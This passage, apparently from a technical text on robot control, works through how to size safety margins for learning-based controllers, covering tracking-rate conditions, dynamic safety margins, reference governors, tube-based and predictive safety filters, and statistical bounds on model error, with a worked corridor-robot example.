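In practice the error rarely shrinks to zero. If an error of up to $\mu$ remains, the robot can drift $\mu/\alpha$ past the limit, by the same reasoning that turned $\rho$ into $\rho/\eta$. With $\alpha = 2$, a remaining error of 0.02 m/s adds 1 cm to the margin.

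### When the controller lags behind

The condition $\lambda > \alpha$ is easy to misapply, because the simplest tracking controller doesn't meet its assumption. Such a controller accelerates in proportion to the error:

$$\dot v = \lambda\,(v_s - v).$$

If $v_s$ were constant, the error would shrink at the rate $\lambda$. But $v_s$ falls all the time as the robot nears the wall, and the controller is always catching up with it. Inserting $v_s = \alpha d$ and $\dot d = -v$ gives

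$$\ddot d + \lambda\dot d + \lambda\alpha\,d = 0,$$

which is the second-order model again, with the wall as the target and a damping ratio of

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}}.$$

The damping ratio reaches 1 only when $\lambda \ge 4\alpha$. Below that, the robot overshoots the wall. With $\lambda = 5$ and $\alpha = 2$, which comfortably satisfies $\lambda > \alpha$, a robot that approaches at 1 m/s and starts to slow down 0.5 m from the wall ends up 1.3 cm beyond it. Saturation doesn't cause this, since the braking never exceeds 1.4 m/s². To avoid the overshoot with the same $\lambda$, the designer would have to lower $\alpha$ to 1.25 and start slowing the robot at 0.8 m. Even then, the robot needs an additional gap if it is driving faster than the safe velocity when the filter takes over.

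Molnar and colleagues' simulation fits this stricter rule. They steered a point robot around two obstacles using a proportional controller with a gain of 1 per second. The robot stayed safe with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and 0.2 but collided at 0.5 and 1. The value 0.5 satisfies $\lambda > \alpha$ but not $\lambda \ge 4\alpha$. Their theory allows for these collisions because it treats changes in the safe velocity $v_s$ as a disturbance for such a controller and guarantees only that the robot stays within a somewhat larger set. The full guarantee requires a controller that also accounts for how $v_s$ will change, which needs a model of the robot's dynamics.

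Molnar and colleagues used a cautious $\alpha = 0.2$ per second in their hardware tests, where a racing drone and a four-legged robot both avoided obstacles. At this value, a robot 1 m from an obstacle can approach it at no more than 0.2 m/s. They did not tune $\alpha$ for speed and note that the drone could probably have used a higher value.

### Estimating the tracking rate from data

Manufacturers rarely give a value of $\lambda$ for their built-in controllers. Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, estimated it for a UR5e, a common industrial robot arm. They gave two joints new target velocities and recorded how the errors died away. They then trained a neural network to find a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity $V$ that is zero when the error is zero and satisfies $\dot V \le -\lambda V$, which means it decays at a rate of at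 least $\lambda$. They repeated the training with different values of $\lambda$, halving the search interval each time, to find the largest one that still worked.

The search used 99 training samples and returned $\lambda = 5$ per second. Because of measurement noise, the condition held only with a small allowance, $\epsilon = 0.0274$. A test on 499 new samples showed, with 99 percent confidence, that the violation rate is at most 7.39 percent. Most of that figure comes from the limited number of samples rather than from observed violations.

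Shen and colleagues added $\epsilon$ to the filter's inequality, where it acts as a condition margin and keeps the robot a distance of at least $\epsilon/\alpha$ from the limit. They then steered the joints towards forbidden regions and recorded the smallest clearance, in units of joint angle:

| $\alpha$ (per second) | $\epsilon/\alpha$ | Measured clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.0885 |
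| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0417 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.0171 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

With $\alpha$ between 10 and 50 and no allowance, the joints entered the forbidden regions by 0.0011 to 0.0028. This comparison both raised $\alpha$ and removed the allowance, so it doesn't separate their effects.

The estimated rate $\lambda$ also needs to be halved before it is used in the gap formula. Shen and colleagues' $V$ is quadratic in the error, so when $V$ shrinks at the rate $\lambda$, the error is only guaranteed to shrink at $\lambda/2$. In their numerical example, the state decays no faster than $e^{-t}$, yet the search returned a rate of 1.5. For the UR5e, the halved rate is 2.5 per second, so the guarantee would not cover $\alpha = 4$, although that setting worked in the test. With $\alpha = 2$ and an error of 0.5 m/s, a designer who used $\lambda = 5$ without halving it would set a gap of 0.17 m, while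 the corrected rate requires 1 m.

### From a simple model to the full machine

Some machines cannot reduce their error steadily. A drone has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so its velocity error may grow for a moment before it falls. Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions*, require only that the error has fallen sufficiently at some point within each time window of fixed length. The tracking rate must still exceed $\alpha$, and the gap grows with a peak factor $M$, which bounds how far the error can rise above its starting value. In the simplest case the gap is

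$$d_0 \ge \frac{M|e_0|}{\lambda - \alpha}.$$

If the error can rise by half before it falls, $M$ is at least 1.5, and the gap in the earlier example grows from 0.17 m to 0.25 m.

A similar question arises when engineers train a policy on a simplified simulation and then run it on the full machine. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study this for systems such as a quadrotor, in which the tilt affects the position but the position doesn't affect the tilt. During training, the policy chooses the tilt directly, as if the quadrotor could take it up at once. On the full machine, a tracking controller has to produce it. If the policy is safe in the simple model with probability at least $1-\delta$, then on the full machine

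$$P(\text{safe up to time } T) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-a}\,(e_0 + \beta D).$$

Here $L$ measures how strongly an error in the tilt affects the position, and $a$ is the fraction of the tracking error that remains after each step. $D$ bounds the total change in the policy's tilt commands over the run, and $\beta$ determines how much error each change adds.

With illustrative values of $\delta = 0.01$, $L = 0.1$, $a = \beta = 0.5$, $e_0 = 0.05$ and $D = 0.5$, the guaranteed probability falls from 99 to 93 percent. If the run lasts ten times as long and $D$ rises to 5, it falls to 48 percent. The bound is therefore most useful for short runs with smooth commands. Because it gives a probability, a designer can use it to identify a tracking controller that is too slow, but not to set a margin in metres.

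FaSTrack, a planning method that Herbert, Chen and colleagues published in 2017, uses reachability analysis to calculate in advance the furthest the real machine can stray from a plan made with a simple model, whatever the plan's next move. The planner then enlarges every obstacle by this distance, called the *tracking-error bound*. Like other grid-based reachability calculations, the calculation becomes impractical when the model has many variables.

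Suppose the corridor robot's plan may move at 0.5 m/s and reverse instantly. When the plan reverses, the robot needs half a second of full effort to match the new velocity, and in that time it moves 0.25 m relative to the plan. If it was 0.125 m behind the plan before the reversal, it ends up 0.125 m on the other side of it. The robot can't guarantee a smaller error than this, so the tracking-error bound is 0.125 m. At 1 m/s the bound would be 0.5 m, which would leave only the middle metre of the corridor for the plan. The bound is much smaller for a plan that changes speed more gently.

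### Dynamic safety margins

All the methods so far set a gap from general properties of the controller. A *dynamic safety margin* instead depends on the current state. It is the smallest distance there would be between the machine and the limit if the controller kept its present target forever. Suppose the corridor robot stands 0.3 m before a hold point that is 5 cm from the wall. It will pass the hold point by 2.8 cm, so its dynamic safety margin is 2.2 cm. If the margin were negative, the robot would hit the wall even though the hold point is safe.

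Control engineers use this quantity in a *reference governor*, a component that leaves the controller alone and adjusts its target. In the explicit version that Freire and Nicotra (2024), in *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions*, build on, the target $g$ moves according to

$$\dot g = \Delta(x, g)\,\rho(g, r),$$

where $\Delta$ is the dynamic safety margin, $r$ the position the robot should finally reach, and $\rho$ the preferred direction and speed. The target moves quickly while there is plenty of clearance and stops when the margin reaches zero. The robot then settles at the present target, which is safe by the definition of the margin.

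There are two main ways to calculate $\Delta$. The first predicts the path, as in the simulated correction described for inertia, and takes the smallest clearance along it. The second uses a Lyapunov function $V(x,g)$ that never rises while the target stays fixed. Let $\Gamma(g)$ be the lowest value of $V$ at which the machine could be at a limit. Then

$$\Delta(x,g) = \Gamma(g) - V(x,g)$$

is a dynamic safety margin: if $V$ starts below $\Gamma$, it stays below, and the machine never reaches the limit. This needs no simulation, but the result is in the units of $V$, not in metres, and it can be very cautious.

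The hold-point controller shows how cautious. A natural choice for $V$ is

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\dot x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 (x-g)^2.$$

The Lyapunov function $V$ has the same value when the robot stands 0.3 m before the target and 0.3 m beyond it. The Lyapunov margin therefore requires 0.3 m of free space beyond the target, although the robot overshoots by only 2.8 cm. Every quadratic $V$ has this symmetry, so tuning it better would not help. A governor avoids the problem by moving the target in small steps, which keeps the robot close to it.

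Both constructions can treat the actuators' strength as another limit. The fast controller with $\omega = 10$ rad/s would then receive only targets within 2 cm of a resting robot, because a longer move would require more than 2 m/s². This would prevent the saturation that more than tripled its overshoot.

### From governor to safety filter

A governor changes only the target, so the stabilising controller always determines how the machine moves. A safety filter can be less restrictive because it corrects individual commands. Freire and Nicotra prove that the two approaches can be combined, because a dynamic safety margin is a barrier function for an enlarged system made up of the machine's state and the target. The filter chooses the motor command and the target's movement together, staying as close as it can to the policy's command and to the movement needed to reach the final goal.

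The reason is that the filter always has a safe choice, which is to hold the target still and use the stabilising controller's command. The margin then cannot fall below zero, so the filter's inequality always has a solution that the actuators can deliver. A barrier on position alone lacks this guarantee, and it left the corridor robot without any valid command 20 cm from the wall. The number of times one has to differentiate the position before the command appears also doesn't matter.

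In simulations of two nonlinear systems, Freire and Nicotra's filter performed better than the explicit reference governor. Filters that simulate a backup controller could perform better still, but needed more computation. Freire and Nicotra also found that a gentle stabilising controller leaves the filter more freedom than an aggressive one. This is useful for a learning agent because the stabilising controller has to keep the robot safe but doesn't have to do the task well.

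Nakano, Garone and Notomista (2026), in *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility*, return to changing only the target, but use a barrier condition to decide how it moves. Their rule is an explicit formula, so the software doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at each step, and its computing time should be easier to bound. To handle several limits at once, they replace the smallest margin with a smooth approximation that can be too low by up to $\ln(n)/\beta$, where $n$ is the number of margins and $\beta$ is a tuning parameter. With four margins and $\beta = 100$, the error is at most 0.014 in the units of the margins. The method performed comparably to existing governors in their simulations. They prove that the target reaches its goal if the set of safe targets is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.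 Without such conditions, the target can get stuck on the way.

### Adding disturbances

The basic margin assumes that the machine follows its predicted path exactly, so an outside push can make the filter's guarantee fail. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) extends both constructions to disturbances of limited size. The Lyapunov version calculates how high a disturbance can push $V$ and accepts a target only if the whole region where $V$ is below that value is within the limits. The path version requires enough clearance for a tube around the predicted path, and the tube widens with time up to a fixed radius. This radius is finite only because the controller must also pull neighbouring paths together.

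A simulation compared the two with the earlier path method, which ignores disturbances, using a cart that could accelerate at up to 20 m/s². The cart had to stay within 0.8 m of its starting point while a disturbance of up to 2 m/s² acted on it and the main controller steered it toward 1 m. The earlier method was fastest, but it went slightly past a limit and needed slack because its inequality sometimes had no solution. Both new versions stayed within every limit without slack. The Lyapunov version was slower than the earlier method and needed the least computation. The new path version rose faster but settled further from the limit because the shape of its tube fitted the limit poorly.

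With Freire and colleagues' values, the Lyapunov version has to keep the target about 0.28 m from the 0.8 m limit to provide this protection, which is more than a third of the available distance. Part of this margin is unavoidable with their stabilising controller, since a steady push of 2 m/s² would hold the cart 0.2 m from its target. A stiffer controller would reduce that offset but reach the actuators' limits sooner.

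In the inverted pendulum simulation, the pendulum had to stay within 12 degrees of upright while its target alternated between 10 degrees on one side and 10 degrees on the other. The earlier method worked for about 6.5 seconds, then the disturbance made its inequality impossible to satisfy and the pendulum went past the limit. A five-second test would have missed this failure. Both new versions kept the pendulum within the limit, and the path version was again faster. In both simulations, the filter was given the largest possible disturbance in advance, and the guarantee holds only if that figure is right.

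## Model error: bounding what the model gets wrong

On a real machine, somebody has to find the largest possible disturbance before giving it to a filter, and the model can get other things wrong too. The corridor robot's model assumes braking at 2 m/s², but the real brakes may deliver 20 percent less, or 1.6 m/s². The stopping distance from 1 m/s is then 1/(2 × 1.6) = 0.3125 m instead of 0.25 m. The position reading may also be off by 0.02 m, so the robot could be that much closer to the wall than the safeguard assumes.

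Of these two errors, only the braking error depends on speed. At 0.5 m/s, weak brakes add only 1.6 cm to the stopping distance, while the reading can still be wrong by 2 cm.

### Four kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example for the corridor robot | How to bound it before training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameters | The brakes deliver 1.6 m/s², not 2 m/s² | Repeat braking tests with the heaviest load, the weakest battery and the smoothest floor |
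| Missing dynamics | The wheels slip, and the model has no slip in it | Compare predictions with recordings that played no part in fitting the model |
| Disturbances | The floor slopes towards one wall | Take the worst case from the site: a 2 percent slope adds about 0.2 m/s² towards the wall |
| Sensor error | The position reading is off by 0.02 m | Check readings against an independent measurement, at rest and at speed |

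The rows can overlap. A braking test on the sloping floor already includes the slope, so adding 0.2 m/s² afterwards would count it twice.

Missing dynamics are the hardest to bound, because engineers can measure the error only in the states they recorded. To bound it between those states, the designer has to assume a limit on how fast the error changes. Suppose engineers test the brakes at every 0.1 m/s, and the error in the predicted deceleration can change by at most 0.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. Every speed in the tested range is within 0.05 m/s of a test, so the error is never more than the largest measured error plus 0.025 m/s². For a neural-network model, the designer can calculate a limit on how fast the model's output changes. Schoellig and colleagues give one for common networks, the product of the norms of the weight matrices. Bounding the error also requires a limit for the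 real machine, which has to come from physics or tests.

Proofs usually combine several of these errors into one disturbance. Schoellig and colleagues do this for a linear model, which predicts the next state from the present state $x$ and the command $u$ as $\hat A x + \hat B u$. If the true matrices are $A$ and $B$ and the outside disturbance is $w$, the prediction misses by

$$\tilde w = (A - \hat A)\,x + (B - \hat B)\,u + w.$$

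The designer then bounds $\tilde w$ over all allowed states and commands. This is simple but too conservative. A 20 percent error in the brakes is treated as a possible disturbance of 0.4 m/s² on every step, even when the robot is coasting and the brake error has no effect.

### The one-step condition

For a filter that adds $\rho$ to its barrier condition, the proof that the limit holds takes one line. If the real value of $h$ never falls short of the prediction by more than $\rho$, then

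$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge h(\hat x_{t+1}) - \rho \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t).$$

The second inequality is the filter's own condition. If $h(x_t)$ is zero or positive, $h(x_{t+1})$ is too, and the same holds at every later step. The proof uses only the size of the error, so it holds regardless of the error's cause, its probability or the action the policy proposed.

The filter must find a suitable command on every step, and weak brakes can prevent this. For example, let the barrier be $h = d - v^2/(2b)$ with $b = 2$ m/s², steps of 0.05 s, $\eta = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.01$ m. The robot is 30 cm from the wall at 1 m/s, so $h$ is 5 cm. In the model, full braking keeps $h$ at 5 cm, which just satisfies the condition. The real brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s², so $h$ drops to 4.04 cm. That error is within $\rho$, but the condition now requires at least 4.2 cm at the next step. The model predicts only 4.04 cm under full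 braking, so no command satisfies the condition. The robot needed 31.25 cm to stop with its real brakes, so it hits the wall even if it brakes fully throughout.

The remedy is to model the weakest brakes. With $b = 1.6$ m/s² in both the barrier and the prediction, full braking holds $h$ steady in the worst case and raises it in every other. If the barrier uses 1.5 m/s² instead, even the weakest brakes raise $h$ by about 3 mm per step at top speed, which gives the filter some ability to recover from other errors. The model's parameters should therefore include any known actuator weakness, and $\rho$ should cover the remaining error.

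An error in the position reading needs less room in $\rho$ than one might expect. If the reading shows the robot a distance $e$ too far from the wall, both the present $h$ and the predicted $h$ are too large by $e$. The filter in effect enforces

$$h(\hat x_{t+1}) + e \ge (1-\eta)\,(h(x_t) + e) + \rho,$$

with $\hat x_{t+1}$ as the prediction from the true position. This simplifies to

$$h(\hat x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t) + \rho - \eta e,$$

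so an extra $\eta e$ in $\rho$ is enough. For 2 cm and $\eta = 0.2$ that is 4 mm, which converts to a distance margin of 2 cm. A designer who put the full 2 cm into $\rho$ would get a gap of 10 cm. (The cancellation requires a correct speed reading.)

### How errors grow over a longer prediction

Some safeguards look many steps ahead, and then each step's error feeds into the next. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after $k$ steps. If each step adds an error of at most $w$, and an existing difference can grow by at most a factor $L$ per step, then $e_{k+1} \le L e_k + w$. Starting from zero, this gives

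$$e_k \le w\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) = w\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}.$$

For $w = 0.01$ m, the bound depends on $L$ as follows:

| Steps ahead | $L = 1.1$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 m | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| 5 | 0.06 m | 0.05 m | 0.034 m |
| 10 | 0.16 m | 0.10 m | 0.045 m |
| 20 | 0.57 m | 0.20 m | 0.049 m |
| 40 | 4.43 m | 0.40 m | 0.050 m |

(At $L = 1$ the fraction is undefined, but the sum is $kw$.) The corridor robot takes twenty steps per second. With $L = 1.1$, a margin for one second of prediction would take 0.57 m from each side and leave about 0.86 m of the corridor. A margin for two seconds would be wider than the corridor.

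Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control*, trace this sum to an early robust method for nonlinear systems, whose inventors noted that a single worst-case $L$ can be far too cautious. This is especially a problem for the many learned models that take a history of past readings as input, because they copy most of that history unchanged into the next step. With the usual measure of distance, $L$ then can't be below 1, however stable the machine is, and the bound grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

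The column for $L = 0.8$ differs from the others because earlier errors shrink by 20% at each step. The total error therefore never exceeds $w/(1-0.8) = 0.05$ m, however long the prediction is. Few machines shrink errors this way on their own, but a feedback controller can make them do so.

### Tubes

*Tube-based predictive control* uses such a controller to keep the real machine near a plan. The software plans a path $z_0, z_1, \dots$ with planned commands $v_0, v_1, \dots$, as if the model were exact. The motors receive

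$$u_k = v_k + K(x_k - z_k),$$

where $K$ is a feedback gain that pushes the real state $x_k$ back towards the plan. If the feedback shrinks any deviation to 0.8 of its size in each step, and model error adds up to 1 cm, the robot stays within 5 cm of the plan. The region around the plan that must contain the real state is the tube. The plan therefore has to keep 5 cm further from the wall than the robot itself may go.

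The plan also has to leave some actuation authority for the feedback. If correcting a 5 cm deviation takes up to 0.5 m/s² of braking, the plan can use only 1.5 of the robot's 2 m/s², and its stopping distance rises from 0.25 m to 0.33 m. A stronger gain makes the tube narrower but leaves less braking for the plan, so the narrowest tube may not give the smallest total margin.

The tracking-error bound in FaSTrack has the same purpose as a tube, but it allows for any move the plan might make. A tube covers only model error and disturbances, because its plan is computed from the machine's own model.

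### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* turns this kind of planning into a check on the policy. At every step it looks for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the policy's command and ends in a base set where a simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2$$

subject to the model's equations, a distance of at least $r_i$ from the limit at each predicted step $i$, and a final state inside the base set with $r_N$ to spare. The filter sends only $u_0$ to the motors, then measures the state and plans again. If the policy's command allows a safe continuation, it passes through unchanged.

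The software can make the same check by simulating one fixed manoeuvre, using the backup controller described for inertia. Schoellig and colleagues treat that design as a simulation-based variant of the predictive filter. Searching over all command sequences accepts more states but takes more computation. For a linear model with limits made of flat surfaces, the search is a quadratic program, a standard problem with reliable solvers. For a nonlinear model, the search is usually harder, and a solver can get stuck.

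The distances $r_i$ come from the tube and must grow along the prediction. With the numbers above, $r_1$ is 1 cm, $r_2$ is 1.8 cm and $r_3$ is 2.44 cm. Suppose the filter finds a plan now, and one step later the robot is 1 cm closer to the wall than planned. The filter can reuse the old plan without its first command. The next point in that plan was at least 1.8 cm from the wall. The feedback shrinks the deviation to 0.8 cm by then, which leaves the 1 cm required for a first step. The point after that has 2.44 − 0.64 = 1.8 cm, which is the distance required for a second step. The base set's controller supplies the missing last command, provided it can hold the machine in the base set despite the same errors. So if a safe plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. If $r_i$ were the same at every predicted step, this argument would fail at the first deviation.

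This design doesn't need a barrier function, which can be hard to find for a complicated machine, but the designer has to bound the error over the whole prediction, not just one step. For the corridor robot, whose barrier function is one line of algebra, the one-step filter is the better choice.

### Where the bound on the error comes from

All of this depends on $w$ or $\rho$, which the designer can get from worst-case assumptions or from statistics. A worst-case bound covers every case its assumptions allow. A statistical bound lets a stated fraction of cases fall outside it, and needs data that resemble the machine's later operation.

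Most robust controllers that learn while they operate have assumed from the start a worst-case set of parameters that contains the true ones. Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, calculate such a set from data instead. They first run the machine under a preliminary controller and add a random signal to every command so that all the parameters can be estimated from the data. A least-squares fit then gives an estimate and a radius around it within which the true parameters lie with a chosen probability. The radius shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ samples, so halving it takes about four times the data. Their controller plans with a tube for every parameter value in this set. As more data arrive, it keeps only the overlap of the old and new sets, so the set never grows.

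The guarantee requires a linear system whose whole state can be measured and a disturbance with a known limit. The formula for the radius also contains the size of the true parameters, which the experiment is meant to find, so the designer needs at least an upper limit on that size beforehand. The preliminary runs take place before the margin exists, so the corridor robot should do them in an open hall. For a machine that is unstable by itself, Lei and colleagues suggest many short runs with a reset after each.

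*Gaussian processes* can represent missing dynamics as well as wrong parameters. A Gaussian process treats the unknown part of the model as a random function and gives a prediction and a variance, which normally grows with distance from the data. About 95 percent of cases should fall within two standard deviations of the prediction, but only if the noise follows the assumed distribution and the designer has chosen a suitable kernel, the formula for how similar the function's values are at two points.

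Schoellig and colleagues use the example of a car on bumpy ground to show how much the choice of prior matters. The true ground height is a regular wave of 1 cm, and the data have a gap in the middle. A regression built from the right periodic functions predicts the wave correctly across the gap. A Gaussian process with well-tuned settings assumes less about the ground's shape and widens its uncertainty band there, as it should. With the wrong settings, both methods can give wrong predictions with narrow bands, and a designer who used such a band as a margin would get no warning from the method. Gaussian processes are also slow on large data sets, since the time to fit one typically grows with the cube of the number of samples. They predict one step at a time, and common ways of extending them over many steps are approximations.

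*Conformal calibration* makes no assumption about the shape of the error. Xu and colleagues apply it separately to each step of a prediction. They run the finished model on $m$ recordings that it has not seen, note the largest error in each at a given step, and sort these errors. The margin is the error with rank

$$\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counted from the smallest, where $\alpha$ is the share of misses the designer will accept. The *coverage*, the share of steps on which the real error stays within the margin, is then at least $1-\alpha$ on average. With 19 recordings and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin is the largest error in the set. With fewer, the method returns an infinite margin. For $\alpha = 0.001$ it needs at least 999 recordings.

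The method requires the recordings and the later operation to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. A policy that changes during training can violate this requirement. At 20 steps per second, 95 percent coverage leaves one miss per second on average, and 99.9 percent leaves 72 per hour. Most misses are harmless because the robot is nowhere near a wall. But coverage is an average over all situations, so misses could cluster near the walls if the model is worst there.

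Xu and colleagues tested the method on a detailed simulation of a four-storey apartment building in its coldest week. The controllers had to keep eight zones between 19 and 24 °C at low cost. In a stress test, the calibrated margins removed every temperature violation for two learned controllers and 99.4 percent of them for a controller that planned online. Training the model together with the policy, rather than before it, reduced the average margin for the first step by 31 percent.

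The guaranteed probability of staying within the limits was much lower than the observed rate, with a median of 0.814 for the jointly trained version and 0 for the conventional one. Part of the difference is statistical. Even if all of 1,000 independent test cases pass, the formula with 95 percent confidence and $\alpha = 0.05$ guarantees only about 91 percent, and only for the next control step. Predicting further ahead can also make the limits impossible to satisfy. The comfort range is 5 °C wide, so once the margin for a later step exceeds 2.5 °C, no temperature satisfies both tightened limits. Models trained to predict several steps ahead kept the margins smaller.

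### Filters built on neural-network ensembles

For machines with many variables, researchers often use an *ensemble*, several neural networks trained on the same task. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the size of the differences can serve as a warning. It doesn't bound the error by itself, because the networks can all make the same mistake. If no recording contains a wet floor, for example, they may all predict the same dry-floor braking.

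Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, build a predictive safety filter on such an ensemble. They separate the randomness of the machine from the networks' ignorance and compute, for each variable,

$$G = \frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance} + \text{disagreement variance}}.$$

If the noise variance is 1 and the disagreement variance is 0.25, $G$ is 0.8. The filter accepts a plan only if the tube stays within the limits and the average of $G$ stays above a threshold throughout the tube. The second condition keeps the optimiser from exploiting model errors, since a plan through unknown states can look safe just because the model is wrong there. For instance, a corridor robot with data up to 0.5 m/s might have to stay near that speed until it has gathered data at slightly higher speeds.

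They prove that the tube contains every state the machine can reach. The proof assumes that, wherever $G$ is high enough, the networks have no systematic error and never underestimate the noise. It also assumes limits on the noise and on how sharply the dynamics curve. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, where these constants were known, all 100,000 runs stayed inside the predicted tube.

For reinforcement learning, Frauenknecht and colleagues used a simpler version that left out the allowance for curvature and the feedback that keeps a tube narrow. It also permitted violations, at a penalty, when no safe plan existed. They acknowledge that these changes break the guarantee. In simulations of a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone, the filter still led to fewer violations than an earlier ensemble filter without the certainty requirement. The reduction was larger on the cart-pole and the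 drone. The policies earned about as much reward as unfiltered ones. Solving the planning problem is still too slow for real-time use.

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) avoid that planning by training the filter itself. The filter learns inside the ensemble model, where failures do no harm, and a run ends with a penalty if it reaches a failure or a region where the model is uncertain. The trained filter then supervises a policy on the real task. Data from that task improve the model, which shrinks the uncertain region and allows the next filter to be less restrictive. On the cart-pole and a simulated walking robot, this method reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established safe-learning methods. Some failures remained possible, because behavior that is safe in the model is only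 sure to be safe on the real task where the model is accurate.

These results are a good reason to keep a learning agent where its model has data, but they don't give a margin in metres that a designer could rely on from the first step. An afternoon of braking tests can bound the corridor robot's two important parameters, so the worst-case figures are the safer choice.

### What happened when the mass changed

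*Learning When to Act* tested how a wrong parameter affects a filter with a fixed margin. Its policies choose a command and how long to hold it. The filter uses the nominal mass to predict the angle at the end of the hold. If the predicted angle passes a threshold, a backup controller takes over with the shortest hold. The margin is the gap between this threshold and the angle at which the backup controller would reach the limit of its actuators. The test multiplied the real mass by 0.7 or 1.3 and left the filter unchanged.

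| System | Margin | Interventions at 0.7 × mass | At nominal mass | At 1.3 × mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.9° | 30.5% of steps | 0% | 5.0% |
| Cart-pole | 17.9° | 13.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Quadrotor | 9.0° or 2.4° (see below) | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.14% |

The pendulum stayed upright in all 100 episodes at 0.7 times its mass, so the filter's interventions worked as intended. The intervention rate had a standard deviation of almost 25 percentage points across episodes.

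The paper's explanation for the quadrotor's low rate, a 9.0° margin, is doubtful. The thresholds it lists for the quadrotor are 9.6° and 12.0°, a gap of only 2.4°, which is hardly more than the pendulum's. The cart-pole has by far the largest gap and still needed many interventions.

The equations of motion explain this better. The quadrotor's tilt depends on the motors' torque and the moment of inertia, which the simulation sets separately from the mass. Changing the mass therefore left the tilt prediction as good as before, and the intervention rate stayed the same as at nominal mass. In the pendulum's equation, the motor's effect is inversely proportional to the mass, so at 0.7 times the nominal mass each command has 43 percent more effect than the filter predicts. At full torque over the longest hold, 0.4 s, this alone shifts the angle by about 12°, six times the 1.9° margin. Over the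 backup controller's 0.05 s hold, the shift is under 0.2°, well within the margin.

The intervention rate also depended on the policy. With the same filter and margin, but after training with masses between 0.6 and 1.4 times the nominal value, the pendulum needed no interventions at 0.7 times its mass, and the cart-pole's rate fell to 0.16 percent. A low rate can mean that the margin is generous, that the policy is conservative, or that the test changed a parameter that doesn't affect the protected quantity. A real test of the quadrotor's tilt margin would have had to change the moment of inertia.

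## Combining the terms into one margin

When the corridor robot drives at a wall at 1 m/s, its safeguard has to trigger about 0.51 m before the wall:

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 1 m/s × 0.15 s | 0.150 m |
| Braking with the weakest brakes | 1² / (2 × 1.6) | 0.3125 m |
| Overshoot | 9.5% of a 0.3 m move | 0.028 m |
| Position reading | largest error | 0.020 m |
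| Total | | 0.5105 m |

Model error has no separate row because two rows already include it. The braking distance includes 6.25 cm for weak brakes, and the last row is the reading error.

The overshoot row assumes that the robot brakes to a halt and the backup controller then moves it up to 0.3 m closer to the wall, to a hold point. If the designer instead puts the hold point further from the wall than the robot's stopping point, the robot overshoots away from the wall, so the row no longer applies and the total falls to 0.48 m.

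### How the total varies with speed

A speed-dependent margin again has to allow for acceleration during the response time. For speeds up to 0.7 m/s, it is

$$M(v) = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + \frac{(v+at)^2}{2b} + 0.028 + 0.020,$$

with a response time $t$ of 0.15 s, an acceleration $a$ of 2 m/s² and the weakest braking $b$ of 1.6 m/s². At 0.3 m/s, the robot covers 0.045 + 0.0225 m before it brakes and reaches 0.6 m/s, so

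$$M(0.3) = 0.0675 + \frac{0.6^2}{3.2} + 0.048 = 0.228 \text{ m}.$$

Above 0.7 m/s, braking always starts from the top speed of 1 m/s.

| Speed at the trigger (m/s) | Travel during the response (m) | Speed when braking starts (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Total with overshoot and reading error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 0.3 | 0.028 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.6 | 0.113 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.35 |
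| 0.7 | 0.128 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.150 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.51 |

Almost all of the saving comes at low speed. At 0.7 m/s the margin is only 2 cm smaller than at 1 m/s.

Calculating every term from the speed at the trigger leaves out the speed gained before the brakes respond, which makes the margin 18 cm too small at 0.7 m/s.

### Sum, root of squares or simulation

A plain sum is safe as long as every bound holds. It can be larger than necessary, because it allows for the slowest response, the weakest brakes, the largest overshoot and the worst reading all occurring in the same approach. If these were independent and each occurred in one approach out of 100, all four would occur together in one approach out of 100 million.

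Some of the terms in a margin share a cause. If a load makes the robot 25 percent heavier, the brakes deliver 20 percent less deceleration, the damping ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.54, and the overshoot on a 0.3 m move rises from 2.8 to 4.1 cm. The total of 0.51 m is then more than 1 cm too small, because it combines the braking term for a loaded robot with the overshoot for an empty one. Engineers should therefore measure all the terms under the same worst conditions.

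Another common way of combining errors is to take the root of the sum of their squares. For the corridor robot this gives

$$\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.3125^2 + 0.028^2 + 0.02^2} = 0.35 \text{ m},$$

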